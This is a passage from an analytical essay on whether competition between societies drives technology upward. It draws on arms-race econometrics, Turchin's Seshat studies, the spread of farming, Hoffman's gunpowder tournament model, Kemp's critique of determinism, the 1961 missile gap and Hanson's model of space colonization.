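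Later researchers usually looked at each side separately, to see whether its spending followed its rival's. Smith reports that most surveys of this work find only limited evidence of stable reactions. Spending by India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997 showed more evidence of a steady pattern of action and reaction, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Results for Greece and Turkey, also long-standing rivals, have been poor. *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) says that researchers had tried various models and data sets and found little sign of a clear-cut race between such rivals.

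This doesn't prove that governments ignore their rivals. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, argue that how strongly rivals react to each other is unlikely to stay constant over time, and that the evidence largely confirms this. A new leader or a new weapon can change how worried a government is, and an equation with fixed values will fit badly even if fear is driving the spending. They also warn against looking at two countries in isolation, since India, for instance, has to think about China as well as Pakistan.

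Other scholars emphasize domestic causes. The political scientist Dieter Senghaas concluded from histories of individual weapons that the action-reaction account was highly dubious at best, and that internal demands drove each country's armaments policy. But domestic politics can also determine how strongly a government responds to danger abroad. Von Hagen Jamar (2017) finds that, in the long nineteenth century, democracies invested in their militaries in proportion to the foreign threats they faced, while autocracies responded less. *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures* (Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett, 2012) also treats military spending as a product of foreign threats and domestic conditions, including democracy and economic output.

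The evidence seems to support a modest role for fear. Some governments arm more when they face more danger, but few pairs of rivals have followed anything as regular as Richardson's equations. Richardson would not have been very surprised, since he said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

Military spending is also a poor measure of technology. Two countries could keep their budgets flat for decades while their missiles became far more accurate. Castle builders and siege engineers competed by improving their designs, so a count of castles would miss most of their arms race. Dunne and Smith suspect that researchers have concentrated on rivals who build up similar weapons because those races are easier to estimate, and that races between unlike opponents may matter much more.

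Fear can thus produce a race between governments that value neither power nor technology, but only if no authority can restrain them, their precautions threaten each other, and they react to each other's arms more strongly than the cost of arming deters them. If Jervis is right that defence has usually had the advantage, these conditions have not always held, and fear alone is unlikely to explain a rise in capability that has lasted for thousands of years. A race also doesn't have to improve technology. In the worked example, each state ends up with 20 units of arms instead of 10, but all 20 could be of the same old design.

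## Does history show competition pushing technology upward?

Weapons have improved enormously over the past ten thousand years, but this alone is weak evidence for competition. The earliest societies had very little technology, so even random gains and losses would have raised the average, because it had hardly any room to fall. According to *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, societies sometimes became smaller and simpler, but increases in complexity seem to have been more common, which suggests that the trend was not just chance. The cause might have been competition, but it might also have been trade or more people having ideas.

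### Ten thousand years of weapons

*Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) tried to separate these influences with Seshat, a databank that turns historians' and archaeologists' knowledge of past societies into standard variables. The sample contains 373 polities, from independent villages to empires, dating from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. Each polity at some time occupied one of 35 areas, roughly 100 by 100 kilometres, in ten regions of the world. The researchers recorded whether each polity had each of 46 military technologies, covering metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications. They counted a technology, whether invented or borrowed, only if the society used it on a significant scale.

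They then combined the technologies into a single score and used conditions in one century to predict each area's score in the next. These were the main effects in the best-fitting model, apart from the area's own earlier score:

| Condition a century earlier | Standardized effect |
|---|---|
| Spread of iron and cavalry | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
| Military technology of areas with related languages | 0.037 |
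| Closeness to the Silk Routes ("centrality") | 0.027 |
| Farm yields | 0.020 |

An area one standard deviation higher on iron and cavalry would have a military technology score 0.047 standard deviations higher a century later, other things being equal. That effect is small, but an area's previous score is by far the strongest predictor of its next one, so gains largely carry over and accumulate. The model accounts for 96% of the variation in military technology, in large part because one century's weapons resemble the last century's. Without the terms that capture such resemblances, it still accounts for 72%.

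The effect of world population is somewhat suspect, because in any given century world population is the same for every area. Anything else that rose steadily across the world might have fitted the data about as well.

Neither a polity's size nor the sophistication of its government, money and infrastructure had a consistent effect on its military technology, though Turchin and colleagues had expected large, well-organized states to invent and adopt more weapons. A polity's connections to other societies mattered more. Arabia had only small-scale societies in the early first millennium, but it took up much of the Eurasian military package around 300 CE, as trade drew it closer to the Persian and Roman empires.

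This is roughly what the selection argument predicts if imitation does most of the work. A society that faces cavalry has to find an answer to cavalry, whatever its size or tastes. But one would expect much the same if useful techniques simply travelled along trade routes, and the Silk Routes carried merchants as well as armies. Geographical closeness to other areas in the sample had no detectable effect of its own, which is awkward for a theory of military pressure, since armies mostly threaten their neighbours. (With only 35 areas across the world, though, few of them were really neighbours.)

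The areas also grew more alike. Between 3000 and 2500 BCE, the first of them came to share ten or more military technologies with another area, and more did so over the following millennia. Turchin and colleagues can't tell how often latecomers adopted these technologies and how often they were taken over by better-armed societies. Either would support the selection argument, unless the adoption was peaceful borrowing. Ruling that out would require a direct measure of competition, such as how often each society fought outsiders, which they leave to future work.

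The upward trend was also interrupted when some technologies disappeared for a time, and measuring in steps of a century probably hides many shorter losses. Military competition should also matter more for weapons than for any other technology, so even a perfect explanation of how weapons advanced would be of little use in explaining civilian technologies such as the loom.

### Larger states and a long plateau

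Capability includes organization, and *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar method to organization. The paper tests 17 possible causes, in more than 100,000 combinations, to try to predict a society's scale, its levels of hierarchy and the specialization of its government.

Farming and war together explained the outcomes best. The spread of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor of all three outcomes, and more productive farming also predicted all three. Irrigation, markets, money and moralizing religion had weak or inconsistent effects, or none. When the researchers replaced war with the useful services a state provides, the models fitted worse by 23 to 63 points, on a scale where a gap of 10 means the worse model has practically no support.

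Cavalry is a good test because large states can't have caused it. Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian seas invented mounted warfare, and no one else invented it independently. In each major part of Eurasia, empires of around three million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did. The change was faster in Hawaii. Several chiefdoms ruled the islands before Captain Cook's expedition arrived in 1778. Soon after Western arms became available, one ruler, Kamehameha, used them to unite the whole archipelago.

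After cavalry had spread, however, the largest empires stayed at about the same size for nearly two thousand years, until gunpowder. States kept fighting one another in that time, and weapons in the leading areas kept improving at a fairly steady rate. Competition apparently pushed empires to the size that horses and iron could support and then kept them there. In the statistical model, too, size settles at a level that depends on farming and military technology, and rises quickly only when something like cavalry arrives from outside. The model therefore explains how a breakthrough changes the societies around it much better than it explains how the breakthrough comes about.

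The study's evidence on war is also indirect. Turchin and colleagues had no record of how often most of these societies fought, so they used the variety and sophistication of their weapons as a proxy for the intensity of warfare. They report a correlation of more than 0.9 between the proxy and a quantitative measure of warfare, which supports using it. But their earlier study had linked weapons to world population and to closeness to trade routes. A society might have had better armour partly because it had better contacts with other societies, in which case the proxy would overstate the intensity of warfare it faced.

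Seshat has weaknesses. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviews the field and recounts its worst failure. In 2019 several of Seshat's creators reported in *Nature* that complex societies came before moralizing gods. Critics then showed that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the researchers had treated missing evidence as evidence of absence. Correcting this reversed the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021. The same mistake would be easy to make with wooden bows and leather armour, which rot. The 2021 study of weapons at least left the gaps in its military score unfilled.

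*The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022) notes that the sample also leans towards large, settled societies. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos think it is an open question whether Seshat's patterns describe human societies in general or only the farming and herding civilizations of the Old World. This is a serious limitation for the selection argument, because the societies that lost early are the least likely to have left good records.

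Turchin restated the argument for competition in his book *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025), and some reviewers found cases it doesn't fit. Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, is sympathetic to the method and regrets that historians ignore it, but points to the Incas, who built an enormous and diverse empire without horses or iron. Turchin and colleagues had suggested that llamas helped by carrying supplies, but Scheidel thinks this explains very little.

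The economist Oded Galor argues in *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation* (2026) that war strengthened large-scale cooperation only where people already had cooperative habits, and that elsewhere it often made divisions worse. If so, competition would widen the gap in cooperation between societies, and the average would rise only if the divided societies then lost out to the cooperative ones or learned to copy them.

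Newer work also complicates the role of farming. *State formation across cultures and the role of grain* compares 868 cultures and finds that intensive agriculture was as likely to be a result of state formation as a cause, although grain growing most likely came first. *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large scale societies* (Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues, 2026) gives crowding a larger role, arguing that more intensive farming packs people together until they deal with too many strangers to rely on personal knowledge and need formal rules. In its model, complexity rises with the one-sixth power of population, so a polity with 64 times as many people is only about twice as complex. Data on hundreds of polities support this prediction. Competition is one of the constraints in the model, but the need for rules would arise even in a crowded society with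 no enemies.

### Did anyone want to be a farmer?

Farming spread over most of the habitable world even though it seems to have made many who adopted it less healthy. According to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, people developed farming independently in about a dozen regions. Population then grew rapidly in many of these societies, and inequality rose in most as they relied more on food production.

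In 1984 the anthropologists Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a collection of regional studies of skeletons. Most of these studies found more signs of infection and poor nutrition after people began to farm. Genetic evidence has since strengthened this finding. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) studied 167 prehistoric Europeans and found that Neolithic farmers were about 3.8 centimetres shorter than earlier people, after adjusting for genetic differences in height. Farming also did not clearly save labour. The economist Samuel Bowles estimated in 2011 how much food the first cereal farmers got per hour of work, counting storage and processing, and found no sign that they did better than foragers.

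Skeletons can be a misleading guide to health, however. Bone takes time to respond to illness, so someone who died quickly of an infection may leave a healthy-looking skeleton, while someone who survived for years leaves a damaged one. James Wood and colleagues called this the osteological paradox in 1992. Height is less affected, which is one reason the finding about it is useful. But height doesn't capture every part of welfare, and early farmers may have valued stored food, a permanent home or larger families enough to accept worse health.

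Larger families would also explain the spread of farming. The cemeteries of early farmers contain a higher proportion of children and teenagers than those of foragers. The demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel took this as a sign of rising birth rates, since a growing population has a larger share of young people. If farmers had more surviving children and needed less land to feed each of them, they could outnumber foragers without being better off.

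A simple equation shows how fast this could happen. If a population grows at a rate *r* and its members scatter at a rate *D*, its frontier advances at a speed of

*v* = 2√(*rD*)

Suppose that farmers at the frontier increase by 2% a year and typically settle about 35 kilometres from where they were born. With generations of 25 years, *D* is about 12.5 square kilometres a year, and the frontier moves one kilometre a year without any need for conquest or copying. Archaeologists have measured a similar pace for the spread of farming across Europe.

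Ancient DNA suggests that this is largely what happened there. Zuzana Hofmanová and colleagues showed in 2016 that early farmers from Greece to Spain descended mainly from people around the Aegean rather than from local foragers. When farming reached Britain around 4000 BCE, people of this descent largely replaced the local population. In several parts of Europe, however, the foragers' share of the ancestry of farming communities rose again over the following centuries. Genes can't show whether the newcomers drove foragers away, married them or just outnumbered them.

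Elsewhere, foragers became farmers themselves. The first farmers of the southern Levant, western Iran and central Anatolia were genetically distinct from one another, and each group descended mostly from local hunter-gatherers, so farming must have spread between peoples or arisen more than once. Foragers in the eastern Baltic took up pottery and later some farming, but they show little sign of Aegean ancestry.

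Farming in Europe is therefore strong evidence for selection through growth. It is weaker evidence that hardly anyone would have chosen farming, because the foragers who began it had no farming neighbours to fear. Economists and archaeologists still disagree about their reasons. In *A review of Economic Prehistory by Dow and Reed*, Bowles and Bogaard (2023) discuss an attempt to explain the change with conventional economic theory. They praise its clear models, but doubt some of its central factual claims and think evolutionary game theory offers better tools. Whatever the first farmers wanted, their descendants had less choice, because once a valley held several times as many people as foraging could feed, they could not all return to foraging.

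### Europe's gunpowder tournament

Military competition left much better records in early modern Europe, and the economic historian Philip Hoffman used them in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). By 1914 Europeans had taken control of most of the world's land. Hoffman attributes this largely to their lead in gunpowder technology, by which he means guns, fortresses, armed ships, and the tactics and organization to use them. He explains the lead with an economic model of a tournament, in which rivals spend heavily for a prize that only one can win.

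Two rulers want a prize worth *P*, such as a province or a glorious victory. To compete, each must pay a fixed cost *b* to set up an army and the means of funding it. Each then decides how much military effort to buy. A unit of effort costs one ruler *c*₁ and the other *c*₂, including the political trouble of raising taxes. Each ruler's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If only one ruler competes, they take the prize without a fight.

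When both enter, their total effort comes to *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). If the second ruler has the higher costs, that ruler can expect to gain

*P* × (*c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂))² − *b*

Suppose the prize is 100 and the fixed cost is 10. If each unit of effort costs both rulers 1, each expects to gain 25 − 10 = 15, so they fight and exert a total of 50 units of effort. If each unit costs the weaker ruler 3 and the stronger ruler still 1, the weaker ruler expects to lose 3.75 (6.25 − 10) and stays out, so there is no war. A tournament therefore needs rivals who are fairly evenly matched.

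Weapons improve in the model because people learn by using them. Each unit of effort is a chance to find an improvement, and rulers keep the best one. In a simple case where improvements are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, one try yields half the maximum on average, the best of nine yields 90%, and the best of 99 yields 99%. Heavy military spending can therefore bring a technology close to the limit of what people know how to do, but only new knowledge moves that limit.

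Hoffman concludes that competition pushes technology upward only when rulers fight often, can spend heavily on war, use gunpowder weapons rather than older ones, and are free to copy one another's improvements. Western Europe met all four conditions for centuries.

Hoffman uses prices to check whether the technology really improved. If guns become cheaper relative to the labour and materials that go into them, or to other goods, gun makers have probably become more productive. He found that the relative price of cannon, muskets and pistols fell in England, France and Germany from the late Middle Ages onwards. Guns also cost more, relative to food, in China and India than in western Europe. Prices don't reflect improvements in how armies used their weapons, so he also looked at firing rates. A French infantryman's average rate of successful fire rose about tenfold between 1600 and 1750, or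 roughly 1.5% a year, thanks to flintlocks, paper cartridges, and bayonets that let every soldier carry a gun. Preindustrial economies as a whole usually improved by a small fraction of 1% a year.

China is the hard case for any theory that war drives technology forward, since the Chinese invented gunpowder and had plenty of enemies. By Hoffman's count, China was fighting foreign enemies more than half the time between 1500 and 1799, about as often as France. But without its wars against nomads, the figure drops to about 3%. Nomads had no cities to besiege, and early muskets were slow and nearly useless on horseback, so spending on horses and bows often made more sense. China was also so much larger than its other neighbours that few of them could challenge it. Its emperors taxed lightly too. In the 1770s, taxes came to about 8 grams of silver a head in China, 61 in France and 180 in England.

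Combined with Turchin's work, this implies that the pressure from the steppe that helped build China's huge states later steered their military spending away from guns. Competition improved the technology that was useful against the current enemy, which is not necessarily the technology with the most potential for improvement.

The historian Tonio Andrade argues in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) that Chinese armies kept up with European ones until well into the eighteenth century, later than many accounts suggest, by adopting and improving foreign cannon and muskets. He thinks they fell badly behind during an unusually peaceful period between about 1760 and the Opium War of 1839. Andrade and Hoffman disagree about the timing, but Andrade's account supports the idea that competition pushes technology upward, since China's weapons improved only while it faced serious rivals. Hoffman makes a similar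 point about Tokugawa Japan, where unification ended the military competition he calls a tournament.

In eighteenth-century India, by contrast, rulers fought constantly and bought guns in a lively market, but still lagged behind Europe. Hoffman blames the political difficulty of raising revenue. This may be right, but it shows how heavily his explanation depends on the conditions he adds to competition. With four conditions and only half a dozen or so major regions to compare, it isn't hard to find a condition that accounts for each region's failure. The prices and firing rates are better evidence, because Hoffman could have looked and found no improvement.

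### Inventors, markets and science

Even if Hoffman is right about guns, most technology is not military, and other theories explain its growth without rival states. The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that more people simply means more inventors. A new idea costs the same to invent however many people use it, so a larger population produces more ideas that everyone can share. Turchin and colleagues give a version of the theory as an equation:

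*dT/dt* = *kNT*

Suppose technology grows each year in proportion to both the number of people and the technology they already have. Suppose also that better technology feeds proportionally more people. Then doubling the level of technology also doubles the population, which quadruples the yearly gain in technology. Technology improves very slowly for thousands of years and then takes off, roughly as it did in history, even without conflict between societies.

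Kremer tested the idea that more people produce more inventions by comparing places that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last Ice Age. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia, and then Tasmania, the same order as their populations. But a larger landmass has room for more rival societies as well as more inventors, so competition could explain the ranking too. Population is also a poor guide to which society leads within a connected region. For example, China had far more people than Britain when Britain industrialized.

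Many economic historians explain the Industrial Revolution mainly by markets. Robert Allen argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that burned coal to save labour paid for themselves in Britain before they did elsewhere. The earliest commercial steam engines pumped water out of mines, and their inventors were not responding to a foreign threat. War did help in some cases. James Watt's engine needed an accurately bored cylinder, and the ironmaster John Wilkinson made one using a technique he had developed for cannon.

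Markets also involve selection, because firms compete as well as states, and a mill with outdated machines can go bankrupt. But governments could have stopped this competition. Instead, they set up and protected many of these markets because they wanted what the markets produced, and Assadi's definition of an evolutionary future excludes competition that people arrange for a purpose. Market competition would come closer to that definition if each government tolerated the disruption only because its rivals were growing richer.

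The historian Joel Mokyr puts more weight on science and on the belief that useful knowledge could improve people's lives. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016) he describes how scholars across Europe shared results by letter, criticized one another and earned reputations by publishing. This would explain how the limit in Hoffman's model moved. His account also depends on rivalry between states, but that rivalry has little to do with weapons. A thinker who offended one ruler could cross a border and find another who welcomed him, so no government could suppress a new idea throughout Europe. If Mokyr is right, Europe's division into many states sped up invention partly by protecting inventors, and it could have done so even if those states had fought much less.

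## Is it selection, or the choices of a powerful few?

Particular officials approved the hydrogen bomb, and particular companies built it. Critics object that attributing the bomb to competitive selection obscures the responsibility of these officials and companies and discourages everyone else from trying to stop them.

### Cremer and Kemp on technological determinism

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) make this objection to research on existential risk. They call the field's most influential school the "techno-utopian approach". As they describe it, its followers hope that people will become more than human, want the future to contain as much well-being as possible, and give the far future overwhelming moral weight. Because only very advanced technology could support that much well-being, the school counts a permanent failure to develop such technology as an existential catastrophe,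 even if people went on living in fair and sustainable societies for a billion years.

Cremer and Kemp argue that this school often seems to assume that dangers "naturally and apolitically arise from inevitable and near-autonomous technological progress". Researchers who think this way look for ways to survive a technology, or try to get protective technologies built before dangerous ones. They rarely ask who is building the dangerous ones and how to make them stop. Cremer and Kemp have seen no full explanation of why controlling the order in which the whole world invents technologies should be easier than banning a few technologies.

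In their main text, Cremer and Kemp leave open whether these researchers believe that nobody can control technology or just want it to advance, but a footnote suggests that the determinism is "prescriptive, not descriptive". Their evidence is that people in the field will consider stopping risky biological research but are reluctant to stop or delay AI, although nobody has shown convincingly that AI is harder to ban. AI, unlike experiments that make viruses more dangerous, is central to the techno-utopian future. In a later version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) also criticize the school for its "alignment with the interests of elites who are also contributing to existential risk".

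The charge of determinism fits some of its targets better than others. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, but the conjecture leaves open whether people could halt development. An article that Bostrom co-wrote in 2021 is a better example, since it called giving up certain technologies "hardly realistic". Dafoe's theory that military and economic competition limits a society's options is harder to dismiss, because it gives a reason why stopping would be difficult. Cremer and Kemp consider it more sophisticated and answer it with historical exceptions.

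One exception is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention banned the hostile use of such techniques, and Cremer and Kemp think it curtailed further research. But rainmaking had never given an army much of an advantage, so governments lost little by giving it up. A treaty that eliminated a decisive weapon would be much stronger evidence.

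Their example from the Industrial Revolution is more interesting. Early on, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines. Manufacturers adopted steam anyway, because they could put the engines in towns, where there were plenty of desperate workers. The owners' interests clearly affected which technology spread. But competition may still have spread steam power, since an owner with cheap and obedient workers could undersell one without them. The example counts against the idea that the best engineering wins, but the selection argument doesn't depend on that idea.

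### Kemp on who creates the danger

*Democratising Risk* identifies military-industrial complexes, enormous technology firms and powerful states as the main creators of technological hazards, and calls them the "Agents of Doom". Kemp also wrote a BBC article about who is causing planetary destruction. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the article traces nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to a single source, "secretive, unchecked, power".

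In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) looks for the origins of that power. He accepts that arms races are a central danger, but asks where the competing countries and companies came from. His answer starts with status, which nearly everyone wants to some degree. People can gain it through prestige, when others admire their skill or wisdom, or through domination, by using violence, intimidation or control of resources. Kemp argues that men are more likely to try domination, as are people who rank high in psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism.

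In this account, other people kept them in check for most of prehistory. Kemp describes a case among the Ju/'hoansi, a foraging people of southern Africa. A skilled but brutal hunter named /Twa had killed three people. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died everyone stabbed the body with spears to share the responsibility.

*The people's history of collapse* (Jehn, 2025), a summary of Kemp's book, sets out the conditions under which this kind of control grew stronger. Would-be rulers needed resources they could see, store and steal, weapons they could keep to themselves, and subjects who could not easily leave. Where all three existed, a few people could build a "Goliath", Kemp's name for a set of hierarchies in which some dominate others to control energy and labour.

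Penguin, the book's publisher, describes the modern Goliath as including the fossil fuel industry, big tech and military-industrial complexes. Jehn emphasizes how few organizations are involved. For example, two countries hold almost all nuclear weapons, and only a handful of companies have any chance of creating general AI. Jehn concludes that changing course may be easier than people think, because so few organizations would have to change.

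Kemp relies on selection more than this summary suggests. He calls the equality of ice-age foragers "a winning strategy", because groups that shared food and had friends far away were more likely to survive a drought or a storm. He differs from Schmookler and Dafoe mainly in thinking that which strategy wins depends on conditions, and that for most of human existence they did not favour domination.

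The archaeological record gives this some support. Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli examined evidence from almost 3,000 skeletons at more than 400 sites older than 10,000 BCE, and found possible signs of violence at only six of the sites. If war was that rare, selection by conquest is a fairly recent development. But many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone, and Kemp accepts that small wars may have happened without leaving a trace.

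Kemp says that the basic psychology behind war has stayed the same throughout history, so his psychological explanation can't explain why arsenals grow in some decades and shrink in others. He points out that diplomacy beginning in the 1980s cut nuclear stockpiles by around 80%. This is good evidence that governments can choose to disarm, but the Cold War was also ending, so they had less to fear from each other.

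### Refusing what the neighbours do

Some societies may have deliberately rejected a rival's way of life. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that neighbouring peoples often define themselves against one another, each knowing what the other does and choosing to do something else.

One of Graeber and Wengrow's main cases is the Pacific coast of North America before European conquest. In the north, nobles held lavish feasts and raided other peoples for slaves, who made up perhaps a quarter of the population in some places. In northern California, peoples such as the Yurok also fished for salmon, but they admired thrift and hard work and kept few slaves. Graeber and Wengrow cite a story from the area in between, in which invaders enslave the local people and grow fat and lazy until their slaves run away. They read it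 as a warning and conclude that the Californians knew about slavery and rejected it.

Specialists on the region have offered less idealistic explanations. Alfred Kroeber, who studied the Yurok in the early twentieth century, reported that they did have some slaves, though these were debtors, not captives. The archaeologists Shannon Tushingham and Robert Bettinger pointed in 2013 to a difference in food. People have to dry salmon soon after catching them, so much of the work on a winter's supply is already done, which makes it worth stealing. Californians relied more on acorns, which are easy to store but take a lot of work to make edible later, so a thief would gain less. Graeber and Wengrow reply that northern raiders mostly wanted captives, not food.

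Both explanations may be partly right. If slaves were most useful for processing a sudden glut of fish, people who lived largely on acorns gave up less by not keeping slaves. The Californians could then act on their principles without losing much, as John Lewis could when it kept its department stores shut on Sundays. They also lived a long way from the most powerful slaveholding societies. The Californians' views on slavery could not protect them when settlers with guns arrived in large numbers after the discovery of gold in 1848 and devastated the peoples of California within a few decades.

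### What does a Darwinian explanation add?

Bagg (2017), in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, thinks it quite likely that Darwinian principles apply to human culture at some level of abstraction. But he argues that most social scientists should carry on as they are, even if selection explained every social practice they care about.

Biologists often learn something by asking how a trait helps an animal to survive or reproduce. A few pressures, such as finding food and avoiding predators, explain a great deal, and the answer is often new. Bagg gives three reasons why the same question is less useful in studying societies:

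- Many more pressures act on a social practice, so it is harder to tell which one mattered.
- Researchers usually can't run controlled experiments to separate them.
- When good evidence does turn up, it tends to confirm something that historians had already considered, because people have lived with these practices and recorded them.

Chance is also a less satisfying explanation in history than in biology. A biologist can accept that a trait spread at random, but a historian would still want to know why those particular people adopted it.

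Bagg's argument partly answers the worry about responsibility. Believing in selection is no reason to stop investigating the powerful. Even if selection explains why great powers have long-range missiles, a historian who wants to know why one of them built 1,000 would still have to read the budget papers and find out who asked for what.

Bagg's third reason is weaker for the distant past, which left few or no records. The link between cavalry and the growth of empires, for example, took centuries to appear, so no single ruler or chronicler could have observed all of it. Researchers can test such patterns by comparing hundreds of societies, but not by studying one ruler's decisions.

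### Two replies to the objection

Dafoe argues that people who emphasize choice and people who emphasize constraint can both be right, because they tend to look at different scales. Someone who follows one laboratory for five years will see engineers and officials argue, bargain and change their minds, while someone who compares many societies over several centuries may see most of them end up with similar weapons, whatever their officials argued about. On the Pacific coast, for example, peoples could differ over slavery for a long time, but none could hold off an industrial society.

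This reply can become impossible to disprove. If a country does without a weapon for fifty years, a defender of selection can always say that the process needs a hundred. To avoid this, the defender has to say beforehand how long the process should take and what should happen to those who refuse. Appealing to the long run is also less useful when a weapon can destroy whole societies in an afternoon. Competition might guarantee that several states get nuclear weapons, but a few people's decisions in a single week could still determine whether anyone uses them.

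A defender can also reply that selection decides which few become powerful. Jehn's summary of Kemp offers some support. Chinese emperors who took less from their subjects tended to stay on the throne longer, but their empires often could not maintain such large armies, which made them easier for neighbours to conquer. Jehn says this is why so many states have relied on domination. People who feel threatened also become more willing to accept authoritarian rule, so dangerous neighbours can strengthen a harsh ruler at home.

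If this is right, Kemp's powerful few are partly a product of the competition he blames them for. But we can't fully predict what rulers will do with power from how they gained it. Two leaders who rose the same way can face the same rival and make different decisions. A leader who has enough slack to show restraint, and doesn't, is responsible for that, even if competition explains how someone like that came to power.

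### A test: the missile gap

If selection is the main cause of the drive toward maximum technology, states that fall behind should lose territory, influence or growth, and the size of a weapons programme should depend on what rivals can do. The choices of a powerful few would be a more likely explanation if a state went without an important weapon for a long time with little harm to itself, or if a programme kept growing after the people in charge learned that they had badly overestimated the threat.

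American officials were in this position in 1961. The Soviet Union had tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and that October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of ICBMs within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these predictions by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

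The forecasts also suited some Americans. Air Force intelligence gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones. The Air Force would operate most of the missiles that the United States built in response. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because secret flights by U-2 spy planes had not found the missiles, but he did not make this evidence public.

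In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that there was no missile gap. That September, with photographs from the first spy satellites, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, though the true number was about four. The United States already had more missiles than that, as well as over a thousand bombers.

The planned American force kept growing anyway. It eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBM, as well as hundreds of missiles on submarines. According to the journalist David Halberstam, McNamara agreed with White House advisers that about 450 Minutemen would have been just as effective, but he told Kennedy that 950 was the smallest number he could safely propose to Congress.

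This is strong evidence that choice, rather than selection, determined the number of missiles. An honest mistake could explain why the build-up began, but not why it continued once officials knew the truth. They could reasonably have worried that the Soviet Union would build more missiles later. But if Halberstam is right, McNamara thought fewer than half as many missiles would be enough, and he was worried about Congress rather than a later Soviet build-up.

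We can learn much less from this case about whether the United States could have done without ICBMs altogether. It had sped up work on its first one in 1954, after the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet rocket programme was real. Few American presidents would have left such a weapon to the Soviet Union alone. Rivalry seems to explain why both countries had ICBMs, though decisions in Washington explain much of why the United States had so many so soon.

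The false alarm also shows a weakness in Dafoe's comparison between military planning and a wind tunnel. A wind tunnel test works because the air behaves much as it would in flight. American planners tested their forces against a Soviet arsenal that did not exist, so their planning could not show them what the real arsenal required.

A defender of selection might argue that it operates in domestic politics instead. Politicians who play down a threat risk losing office to rivals who play it up, so elections may favour leaders who sound alarmed. Kennedy's victory is consistent with this, though his margin was so small that nobody can show the missile gap decided it. But such elections would favour alarm whether or not the threat was real, so the resulting weapons need not match the strength of any actual enemy.

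The Soviet Union, meanwhile, had tried doing without a large ICBM force. Its first ICBM was clumsy and took hours to prepare for launch, so Khrushchev deployed only a few and waited for better designs. Nobody attacked the Soviet Union while it waited, which is some evidence for choice over selection. But in October 1961 American officials announced that they were well ahead, and Khrushchev could no longer bluff about his missile strength. The next year he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up the difference, and had to withdraw them. The Soviet Union then built ICBMs rapidly, and by about 1970 it had more of them than the United States.

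## What would unchecked competition do with the resources of space?

Settlers on their way to another star would be much harder to influence than rivals on Earth. Kennedy and Khrushchev could watch each other's missile programmes and change their own within a few years, but a government would struggle to enforce an order it sent to a ship flying away at half the speed of light. Selection among settlers might therefore continue for a very long time with nobody able to stop it.

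The cosmic commons is the unclaimed matter and energy of space, open to whoever arrives first. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) argues that if settlers race for it without restraint, the ones at the front will eventually be those who do whatever it takes to stay there.

### Seeds and oases

In Hanson's model, space is a desert dotted with oases, such as stars. A ship, which he calls a seed, lands at an oasis and turns the resources there into a colony. The colony grows for a while and then launches more seeds towards oases farther out. Some seeds break down on the way or hit dust. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land there gets it.

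In Hanson's model, values can vary from colony to colony, and each colony is free to act on its own. All colonists have the same technology, which never improves. Hanson thinks this is plausible for a time when people know the laws of physics well and have explored a very wide range of designs. Because the model assumes finished technology, it can show what competition would do with that technology, but it gives no reason to think that competition would produce it.

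Suppose each colony at the front could regularly found two more. Some colonists could then give up the extra colony to advance faster, by launching their ships a little earlier or sending them a little farther. Fewer of their ships would survive, but the survivors would be ahead of everyone else, with only empty oases in front of them. If they didn't die out, their descendants would become the new front, and the colonies that kept founding two would fall behind.

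The same thing could happen again as long as colonies at the front had resources to spare. It would stop when each colony founded, on average, just one more. If they founded fewer, they would die out, and if they founded more, some lineage could go faster. Only lineages moving at the highest speed they can sustain would remain at the front. Hanson's 2008 book chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* compares these lineages to plants, which may scatter thousands of seeds although on average only one grows up to scatter its own.

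Colonists need not value speed to race. Some might race out of curiosity, and others to get away from people they know. Colonists with locust-like values, which favour only growth and the consumption of resources, would do well at the front, but so would anyone else who behaved the same way.

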